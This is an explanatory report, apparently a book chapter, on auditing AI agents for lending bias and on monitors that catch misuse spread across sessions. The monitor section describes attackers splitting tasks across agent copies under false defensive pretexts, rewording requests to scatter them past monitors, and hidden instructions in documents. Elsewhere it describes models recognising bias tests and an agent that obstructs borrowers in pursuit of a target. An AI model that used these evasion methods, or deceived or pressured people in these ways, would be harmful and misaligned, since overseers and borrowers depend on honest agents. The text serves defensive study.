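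In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, submitted its plan to rescind the guidelines for White House review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rescission would leave in place Title VII's own disparate-impact provisions, which an agency cannot repeal. The four-fifths rule never bound lenders, who can keep using it as a rough measure.

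The servicer still has legal reasons to measure unequal effects. If its loans are mortgages, borrowers may be able to bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. New Jersey's rule also allows such claims, though the Mortgage Bankers Association's challenge, which Romero reported, could change that. Even under the new federal rule, a disparity could help show intent. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the agency left that question to the courts.

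### Should unequal effects be enough for liability?

A statistical test can show that a pattern exists, but not that anyone should be liable for it. Supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, particularly when an automated model makes the decisions. Liability for effects also gives lenders a reason to find and replace rules like the servicer's credit-record requirement, even if nobody meant harm.

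Opponents argue that disparate-impact theory has no natural limit, because almost every rule affects some groups more than others. The FTC cites the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. Heriot had not had to pay. The FTC argues that with so many possible violations, officials can choose their targets for political reasons.

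The law has traditionally let a business justify its rule, so a disparity alone does not make the rule unlawful. The FTC considers this defence weak in practice and argues that companies protect themselves by balancing their results by race, which could itself be unconstitutional discrimination. Opponents of the CFPB's rule replied that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing so. They added that approving one borrower does not take a place from another, whereas admitting one student to a college might. This second point is less convincing when a lender has a fixed budget for relief, because approving one applicant may leave less for the next.

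Much therefore depends on who has to prove that a rule is useful. The Uniform Guidelines place that burden on the employer once an adverse impact appears. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department would instead presume that common selection procedures are lawful. In the servicer's case, either the servicer must show that short credit records predict missed payments, or borrowers must show that they don't. Unlike a refused borrower, the servicer has the repayment data and can run a trial.

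AI agents make intent harder to prove. Under the new federal rule, lenders will face claims only where emails or other documents show intentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. If the servicer's agent learned to favour long credit records while pursuing a collection target, no such document may exist. The CFPB accepts that some unequal effects will go unpunished and attributes this to Congress's wording. It also argues that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and discourage models that would extend credit to more people.

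## What do controlled experiments on AI agents reveal that records cannot?

No two borrowers in the loan servicer's records are alike, so a gap between groups could always come from an unrecorded difference. An experimenter can remove such differences. Suppose the servicer writes 100 fictional applications and gives each one to its agent twice, once under a name common in group A and once under a name common in group B. If the agent approves more of group A's copies, and chance can't explain the gap, the name caused it.

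This is a matched-set audit, and it measures something narrower than the records do. The agent refused group B's real applicants mostly for short credit histories, but both copies of a fictional application have the same credit history. An agent that applied the credit rule equally to everyone would therefore pass the audit and still approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

### From résumés to algorithms

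The method comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment, published by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, in which otherwise identical résumés received more callbacks under white-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. According to course slides from Penn HCI, Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that online searches for Black-sounding names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding names to bring up Google ads hinting at an arrest record.

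*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes ways to detect discrimination on internet platforms. One is the "sock-puppet" audit, in which researchers create test accounts that look like particular kinds of user and compare what each account receives. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues built online profiles associated with particular groups to make this comparison. Such audits do not require the company's code or records.

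### Neutral choices and unequal audiences on Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget, and Facebook decides who in that audience sees the ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on ads to test whether Facebook's choice could produce unequal audiences by itself. In most of their experiments, they ran several ads at the same time with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content.

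Different job ads reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing ads reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

Facebook reported the region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers took public voter records from North Carolina, which list race, and built an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Each viewer's region then indicated their race. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case people in different cities wanted different homes.

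The researchers could also investigate the cause, which a record of final audiences would not have revealed. An ad's picture affected its audience far more than its text did. The researchers then made pictures of stereotypically male and female interests 98% transparent, so they looked like blank white squares to people. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience for the invisible "male" pictures was still about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and choosing an audience accordingly.

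If one ad reaches more women than men, that is weak evidence of biased delivery, because more women may have been online that day. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) explains that auditors therefore have to compare pairs of ads. It also warns that errors in inferred race can hide a real difference between the two audiences. The servicer faces the same problem when it estimates race from surnames and addresses.

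Checking each of the advertisers' actions would have revealed nothing wrong, because their targeting was neutral. Ali and colleagues concluded that stopping individual advertisers from discriminating is not enough to prevent discrimination.

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the new system, which works much like a distributional trigger. Its reference distribution is the mix of people in the target audience, weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. If women make up 50% of that distribution but receive 60% of an ad's views, the ad is 10 percentage points off. For gender, Meta had to keep at least 91.7% of housing ads with 1,000 or more views less than 10 points off.

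The researchers ran the same ads with and without the system. The system brought audiences closer to the reference, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The official reviewer couldn't have discovered this extra cost because it worked from Meta's figures, which did not include costs. The target counts views instead of people, so a platform could also meet it by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few users.

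An outside audit of Facebook's job ads by the campaign group Global Witness also influenced a European ruling. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted an algorithm that showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

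### AgentFairBench

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) applied the résumé method to language models that decide whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan, or escalate an emergency patient for urgent evaluation. They wrote 24 short fictional profiles for hiring and 12 each for lending and triage, with no name, age, pronoun or location. Each profile appeared under six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). The model returned a yes-or-no decision and a score, such as a rating from 0 to 100 for a job applicant.

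The models made these decisions under five conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Direct | "Decide directly" |
| Reasoning | An instruction to reason step by step first |
| Length control | An instruction of about the same length that does not ask for reasoning |
| Simulated panel | An instruction to play an advocate and a sceptic who reach a consensus |
| Information request | Permission to request one more item, such as a reference check, before giving a provisional decision |

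Each condition is a single call to the model, in which one model plays both members of the panel and no tool runs. If the model requests a reference check, it receives nothing and decides anyway. The benchmark therefore tests the kind of decision an agent makes, but not how an agent behaves when it uses tools over several steps, and it could not detect effects like those Arslan studied by dividing triage among nine agents.

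The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. They tested Anthropic's Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older open model, in all three domains. The main results for two other Anthropic models, Sonnet and Fable, cover only hiring, with the direct and panel prompts.

### Why six groups look unequal by chance

Haiku changed its score about two-thirds of the time when it received the same prompt again. A difference in scores between names therefore means little until the researchers know how much scores vary when the name stays the same.

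In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the gap between a profile's highest and lowest of six scores by the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. They took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial disparity. But six random numbers usually span a wider range than two, so chance alone would tend to push this ratio above 1.

For any distribution of scores, the average range of *k* independent scores is:

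average range = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

F(x) is the probability that one score is x or lower. The expression in brackets is the probability that x lies between the lowest and highest scores, and adding it up over all values of x gives the average distance between them. For normally distributed scores, the average range is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six. If identical prompts produce scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs will differ by 4.5 points on average. The scores for six names will span 10.1 points on average even if the model ignores names. The ratio of these two ranges is 2.25, so nearly all of the 2.4 in the early draft came from counting six groups instead of two.

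Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of applications at random, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, while six runs will not all agree 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often.

| Number of groups | Inflation for scores | Inflation for decisions with a 10% approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
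| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

The remedy is to compare the six-group range with the range of six runs that differ only by chance. This correction reduced the number of combinations of model, domain and condition that appeared to exceed the noise from 32 of 40 to 10. A servicer that looks for the widest gap among six groups of borrowers needs the same correction.

### Two tests that disagree

Morla and colleagues used two tests for different things. The first checks whether the six scores for a typical profile are further apart than noise would make them. A ratio above 1 means that they are.

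The second test checks whether the same groups consistently score higher. For each profile, a program shuffles the six group labels among the six scores. It then calculates each group's average over all the profiles and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The researchers repeat this 10,000 times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one.

Suppose a model always marks one group down by 2 points, and noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 8 points. Noise alone would spread the six scores for one profile across about 20 points, so a test on one profile would probably miss the penalty. Over 100 profiles, noise would move each group's average by only about 0.8 points, and the 2-point penalty would begin to stand out.

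Six of the 34 combinations in the main analysis gave a positive result on one of the tests, and none did on both:

| Model, domain and condition | Spread relative to noise (95% interval) | Adjusted p-value from shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, reasoning | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, information request | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 |
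| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, panel | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, panel | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 |

The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant. In the first two rows, the scores varied widely, but no group was consistently ahead. Llama's output was also almost identical in many cases, which makes the noise estimate unreliable. The researchers advise caution about these two rows.

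In the other four rows, the groups had a consistent order, but the differences between them were small. The standard deviation of the group effects was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise between identical calls. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on the 100-point scale.

White men's names scored lowest in all four, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment would suggest. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an adverse impact ratio of 0.77. The pattern also appeared in 12 profiles the researchers added later. But the shuffling test shows only that the groups differ, not which one is the exception, and each group had only five names. In a near-significant result from Haiku, Black men's names scored lowest, and the gap was larger than in any of the four.

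The number of significant results also depends on how the researchers count tests. They changed their original plan after noticing that it would count some overlapping data twice. The original plan would have given six significant results, and a stricter correction would have given three.

A failure to find an effect is informative only if the test could have found one. With 24 hiring profiles and two runs of each, the shuffling test would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group 98% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. The researchers recommend 36 profiles and three runs, which would detect the smaller shift 97% of the time. All 1,080 calls for one run of the original benchmark cost about $2.20 on Haiku, so most auditors could afford more profiles and runs.

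### Does the model ask some people for more?

The information-request condition is closest to the servicer's problem, because an agent can burden one group with paperwork even if it approves all groups at the same rate. In hiring, Haiku requested more information for 16.7% of profiles with Black women's names, 13.3% with Black men's, 10% with white men's and 8.3% in each of the other three groups.

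The highest rate is twice the lowest, but each group had only 60 decisions, so the difference is ten requests against five. In the shuffling test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 78% of the time. There was no significant difference in lending or triage either. An earlier version of the paper reported a near-significant result, but this was caused by a programming error that discarded two-thirds of Haiku's data.

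Llama requested more information in 42% to 50% of hiring decisions, so models differ greatly in how often they ask. AgentFairBench has no second request, so a similar test of the servicer's agent would measure only its first request, not the repeated requests that led applicants to give up.

### Bias in everyday decisions

Most audits look at hiring, credit and other decisions that already worry regulators. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead started from the American Time Use Survey, which divides people's days into 465 activities. The researchers paired 268 of these activities with race, gender identity and political ideology in turn. For each of the 804 pairings, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.

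The model then played 20 fictional people from each group, with different names, backgrounds and personalities, and chose for each one. The researchers measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose a given option. Six groups of 20 people choosing at random would typically produce a gap of about 28 percentage points, so the researchers compared each gap with a simulation in which all groups had the same preferences.

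The researchers found 506 cases of bias, covering all 17 of the survey's broad areas of life. This number does not show how common bias is, because they were searching for it. If a situation produced no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could write another, up to three more times. Four attempts at the 5% significance level would produce a false positive in at most about 19% of pairings, so chance alone is unlikely to explain most of the cases. When the researchers gave 306 of the situations to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices differed in the same direction more than 92% of the time.

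Similar assumptions recurred in unrelated situations. Only 25% of "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters tended to choose private options, such as waiting for an enclosed service window. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels over informal ones 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.

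Such assumptions could add up if a personal agent made them about its user. Alexander and colleagues imagine an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal channels. It phones a clinic instead of booking online, and texts a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. Each choice is reasonable, but the user ends up with fewer records to support a later refund request or complaint. The study did not test this, because its characters had stated identities and each situation involved one choice.

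The researchers then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved review. Participants made 8,010 choices between pairs drawn from the 306 situations. They generally did not give the largest disparities the highest priority. The size of a disparity correlated modestly with its priority in cases involving political ideology (0.26), but there was almost no correlation for race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06). Participants gave more priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which every member of a group chose the same option.

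Their votes are not a reliable measure of harm either. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some participants dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren at a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was realistic. An auditor who investigated only the largest gaps would miss different problems from one who investigated only the cases people complained about.

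### What can make an audit misleading?

Names can suggest social status and birthplace as well as race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they inferred from the 30 names in AgentFairBench. The volunteers recognised the intended race every time, but they associated Black-coded names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and never did so for white-coded names. They took people with Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. If the servicer's agent approved fewer applications under Black-coded names, it might be reacting to race, to presumed poverty or to both. Separating the two effects would require names that suggest different races but similar social status.

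Fictional cases can also leave out facts that a real decision depends on. A lending professional rated AgentFairBench's loan profiles 4.33 out of 5 for realism but 2.92 for whether they contained enough information. The triage reviewer objected to the yes-or-no format because nurses assign priorities and do not reject patients. Missing detail can affect the result. Morla and colleagues cite research in which instructions to avoid bias worked in bare test cases but stopped working once the cases included realistic context. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adds some realism by matching fictional candidates with 6,006 real job postings.

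The model may also recognise the test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reused AgentFairBench's profiles in 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one format, a model ranked four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races. The models declared a tie every time, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they said it was a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also declared a tie every time the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They may therefore have declared ties only because the applications were otherwise the same, and these results cannot show how the models would rank real applicants.

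The researchers disguised the test by giving the four applicants different qualifications. Over many rankings, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers then identified the task as a fairness test.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on a five-point scale, but that difference was not significant after correction either. Being first on the list helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference measured. If the servicer's agent ranks borrowers for a limited relief budget, the servicer should randomise the order in which the agent receives them.

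Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting disparities of known size. It reliably detected large ones, but not ones as small as those in dispute. With reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the researchers found that they had mistakenly compared different applications for the two groups. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

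Finally, an audit covers only the situations its designer chose. To look for obstruction or pressure, the servicer would have to simulate borrowers who send payslips late, ignore calls and sometimes refuse, and run the agent on each for a simulated month. At AgentFairBench's price per call, 1,000 such borrowers with 40 agent actions each would cost about $80, though longer histories would raise the price.

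The servicer can also vary facts other than names. Suppose it gives the agent 100 fictional applications with a long credit record, then the same 100 with a short one, and the agent approves 70 and 20. The shorter credit record alone caused 50 more denials. Those approval rates match those in the real files for both groups, so the difference in credit records accounts for the whole 20-point gap.

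## How are campaigns found when they are spread over many sessions and accounts?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Its software divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of the agent. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told the agent they worked for security firms running defensive tests.

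Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions.

The loan servicer has a different problem, which can arise without anyone hiding a forbidden task. But attacks like this one have led researchers to build monitors that judge many sessions together, and the servicer might hope to reuse them.

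### A monitor that works across accounts

Brown and colleagues wanted to join such evidence while requests are still arriving. They built a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier actions or sessions and uses it to judge new ones. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they look from 0 to 1. A standard monitor has only this step, and refuses requests that score too high.
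2. Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster of similar conversations, whichever accounts they came from. It assigns the conversation to the closest clusters, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The monitor stores the conversation in the cluster's record, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by suspicion score.
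5. If the evidence is strong enough, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the new request.

A request can reach the last step because its own score is fairly high or because moderate scores have built up in its cluster. Suppose the monitor refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to at least 2. Five requests in the same cluster, each from a different account and scoring 0.45, would all pass a standard monitor. Their scores add up to 2.25, so the fifth request triggers a review.

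The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one. It is also instructed not to refuse a request merely because it mentions security flaws, which people discuss for many legitimate reasons.

Clusters make this fast enough for live use. Checking every pair in a million stored conversations would take about 500 billion comparisons, while checking one new conversation against the averages of 5,000 clusters takes 5,000. The review in step 5 is slow, but few requests need it, so about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

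### How much does the memory help?

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues had one language model split exercises from computer-security competitions into pieces and give the pieces to other agents without revealing the overall goal. They mixed the resulting conversations with ordinary ones from coding and web-browsing agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

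| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of the campaigns. Even the stricter setting would interrupt 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 of 27,200.

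Recall here is per campaign, while the false-positive rate is per conversation, so a monitor has many chances to catch a campaign with many conversations. A monitor that refused 2.72% of conversations at random would catch about 24% of campaigns with ten conversations each. This makes both recall figures look more impressive than they are, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two monitors.

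The stateful monitor also caught campaigns sooner. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of the campaigns. The researchers counted missed campaigns as detected at the end, so the figures reflect both speed and recall.

The traffic was simulated, and the researchers classed all the competition exercises as forbidden to have something to detect. A real provider also serves security staff who do similar work legitimately, which could raise the false-positive rate. Both monitors ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might improve either.

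Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor, knowing fully how it worked. They found that changes in wording could scatter one campaign across neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several related clusters. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's record too long and caused false alarms, which is partly why the monitor now removes duplicates and ranks the rest.

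The monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch people who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules in a single conversation. They tended to reuse versions of the same approach in new sessions and under new user names, so their attempts fell into one cluster. Brown and colleagues do not consider the problem solved, because an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can complete part of a task undetected.

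### What makes separate actions one campaign?

A monitor needs some way to decide which actions belong together. Four benchmarks use different answers.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) treats everything one user has asked as a unit, even across different sessions. Its benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, assumes that the company can trace sessions to a stable account. The 2026 monitor described above does not make this assumption and relies on similarities in meaning instead.

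*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 24 real incidents and split each into 4 to 16 requests. Its detectors build a graph in which each point is one use of a tool. A line joins two points if, for example, they belong to the same session, mention the same file or web address, or contain nearly the same text.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents CSTM-Bench, which adds a written policy for each of seven kinds of agent. Each policy sets a permitted scope and a few firm prohibitions. For example, a customer-service agent may answer questions about orders but may not reveal internal systems. A campaign is a series of sessions that together violate the agent's policy.

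*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) covers misuse within single conversations. In some of its roughly 6,200 simulated conversations, a user splits a harmful goal into steps, and in others an outside document or email contains a hidden instruction to the agent.

| Benchmark | What counts as a campaign | How it scores early detection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses | One user's questions across sessions | No score for timing |
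| FragBench | The pieces of one reconstructed incident | No score for timing |
| CSTM-Bench | Sessions that together violate an agent's policy | A flag must come before the step that achieves the harmful aim |
| Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | The first flag must fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal |

The high scores on some of these benchmarks are hard to interpret. FragBench's detectors had overall F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Mehta and colleagues ran the attacks in a test environment, but a language model made up the records of the harmless sessions. In an early version, the two kinds of record were almost trivial to tell apart. The researchers then matched the lengths of the sessions and their outputs, but acknowledge that other differences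 may remain. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising which records were made up.

The results also varied greatly between incidents. On one incident with only 16 fragments, no detector had an F1 above 0.063. The best one still classified 94.7% of the actions correctly, but this was easy because nearly all of them were harmless.

### Why more history is not always better

A model given the whole record is worse at finding a scattered campaign than one might expect, because most of the record is irrelevant.

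Brown and Sabbaghi's team first tried a detector that read a user's most recent questions. An attacker could defeat it by asking so many harmless questions in between that the detector no longer read the earlier harmful ones. The team then kept the 30 most suspicious questions from a history of up to 400, however old they were. They measured the result with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful user above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the model Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 for single questions to 0.86 for the selected ones. With a smaller model that the team had trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in a large share of harmless questions still caused many more false positives with both models.

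Azarafrooz tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same record presented in three ways: one session at a time, as the full log, and as 50 entries that a program had selected as unusual. Another model then reworded the sessions that had looked suspicious on their own until most of them no longer did, and Azarafrooz repeated the test.

| What the model read | Original campaigns caught | Reworded campaigns caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
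|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The longest log took up about 15% of what the model could read at once, so the model did not run out of room. In six of the reworded campaigns, the model flagged at least one session when it read the sessions separately but found nothing wrong when it read the full log. The surrounding harmless sessions apparently made the full log look routine.

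With so few cases, some of these differences could be due to chance, and Azarafrooz treats them only as signs of the effect's direction. Models from one company also did both the rewording and the judging. But the result agrees with the earlier finding by Brown and Sabbaghi's team that a short, well-chosen record can be more useful than a long one.

The harmless look-alikes, permitted work that resembles a campaign, matter most to a company like the servicer. In one type, an agent receives a long run of routine approvals and then a request to approve one more item. In the other, two agents each receive half of an instruction. Even the best method flagged three of the 14 look-alikes.

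### How early does a monitor have to act?

Data theft is irreversible, so a monitor that detects it a day late may be useful only to investigators. But a monitor that interrupts a conversation before the agent has done anything harmful may be stopping legitimate work.

Pramod and colleagues therefore gave a monitor credit only if its first flag fell within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. For goals that a user had split into steps, the typical window was ten messages long.

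Their best monitor for such cases used one call to quote relevant passages from the conversation and another to score them. It flagged 93% of the harmful conversations, but its first flag fell within the window in only 50%. A simpler monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation flagged 96% but was on time in only 17%. The researchers allowed up to 10% false positives and chose the most favourable threshold after seeing the results, so a company that had to set the threshold in advance would probably do worse.

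Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, though only one had no harmful content before it. An early flag may be welcome if it leads someone to read the file, but may not be if it automatically blocks the agent.

Some monitors also reacted more to the subject of a conversation than to the agent's conduct. In a further test, the agent refused at the point where it would have taken its first harmful step. With most models, the monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

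CSTM-Bench's measure of early detection is less informative than its definition suggests. The model that read the full log gave one verdict after all the messages had arrived, and Azarafrooz counted a positive verdict as detecting every fragment of the attack. The early-detection score is therefore the same as the score for detection at any time. Brown and colleagues' (2026) step count is closer to what an operator needs, because it measures how much an attacker did before the monitor intervened.

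### Influence campaigns and hidden coordination

Some campaigns consist mostly of material that would be acceptable from anyone else. Mehta and colleagues' incident catalogue includes two influence operations that OpenAI reported in February 2026. One, linked to Russia, involved articles in Spanish, and the other, probably Russian, involved long commentaries on Africa. Suppose such a group runs five accounts, each posing as an independent journalist, and uses a chatbot to write opinion articles for all of them.

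Five opinion articles by unknown, apparently independent journalists are deceptive if the journalists all work for the same people. No single article breaks an obvious rule, so a model that read them one at a time would have little reason to object. A monitor has to look for signs that the accounts are connected, such as shared drafts, similar instructions or matching schedules.

Coordinated deception can also include material that a check on single actions could catch. For example, the same catalogue lists an operation called False Witness, which used forged documents, each wrong on its own, together with fake legal-service identities.

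Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company also disrupted influence operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Of the campaigns that misuse monitors look for, these are the most similar to the loan servicer's, because each article may comply with the rules. But monitors still have to discover who controls the accounts, whereas the servicer already knows that it controls its own agent.

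### Would these monitors catch the servicer's agent?

Suppose the servicer ran Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor, unchanged, on its agent's records. Ana's 35 contacts were polite and accurate, so each might get a suspicion score of 0.02. Her five highest scores would total 0.1, far below the threshold of 2 in the earlier example. If the servicer lowered the threshold to 0.1, it would have to review almost every borrower's file, because the agent sends everyone similar reminders.

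The monitor succeeded in the original tests because it had some suspicion to add up. The standard monitor caught 75% of the campaigns in the easier test, so in most of them at least one piece looked bad enough to refuse on its own. Compliant actions may give no such hints, which would leave the monitor with nothing to add up.

Other parts of the design would work against the servicer:

| What the monitor does | Why it helps to find a hidden attack | What it would do to the servicer's records |
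|---|---|---|
| Groups conversations by meaning | Pieces of one attack often resemble each other | Mix Ana's reminders with thousands sent to other borrowers |
| Removes duplicates | One repeated example cannot dominate a cluster | Delete the repetition that put pressure on her |
| Keeps the most suspicious cases | Harmless material cannot crowd out the evidence | Discard the approvals needed to calculate a gap between groups |

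The servicer can easily fix the grouping. An attacker can change accounts, but Ana has one loan and the servicer knows its number, so it can group all contacts by borrower, including those from separate reminder programs. Misuse monitors usually group actions by who requests them or what they are about, whereas a servicer has to group them by the person they affect.

The monitor's final step could transfer well. Pandey and colleagues found that most models detected a violation once they were given the two runs that revealed it. A model given Ana's whole week, including her text saying she could not pay before the end of the month, would probably detect the pressure too. But the monitor would have to select her file using something other than a suspicion score, such as a count of contacts.

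The model would also need a standard to judge by. In the misuse tests, it looks for signs that separate requests serve a forbidden goal. An agent that delays applications because its training rewarded quick collections may have no such goal, and its records may show no plan to obstruct anyone. CSTM-Bench suggests a partial answer, since a written policy can cover a series of sessions. The servicer could forbid its agent from asking for a document again if the first copy expired only because the agent was slow. The repeated payslip requests would then violate a rule even if the agent had no forbidden goal.

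Such a rule covers only the patterns somebody has thought of. It may also produce the kind of false alarm that CSTM-Bench measures with its look-alikes. For example, a self-employed borrower's long file could resemble obstruction.

If a manager did order the obstruction, the instruction to use every permitted call and document request may appear in the agent's settings or working notes. A monitor that reads those together with the agent's actions could detect the plan more easily than one that sees only the messages to borrowers.

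Timely detection is harder to define for obstruction than for an attack. Pramod and colleagues' window closes when the attacker achieves its goal, but obstruction has no final step to prevent. Of the 800 borrowers who gave up, some did so after one request and others after several. The servicer can at least count the days between the first alarm and Ana's payment, and it could count how many applicants gave up before anyone intervened.

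None of the four benchmarks would show whether an adapted monitor works, because the harmful cases in all of them violate a rule or policy. The servicer could build its own test the same way, by instructing one copy of its agent to delay simulated borrowers using only permitted requests and mixing those records with ones from an agent that is trying to help. The servicer would know in advance which cases were harmful, although deliberate delay may look different from delay that an agent learned by pursuing a target.

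Even a model that read every file would miss the difference in approval rates between groups A and B unless it counted the decisions in each group.

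## How do statistical alarms work, and how much data do they need?

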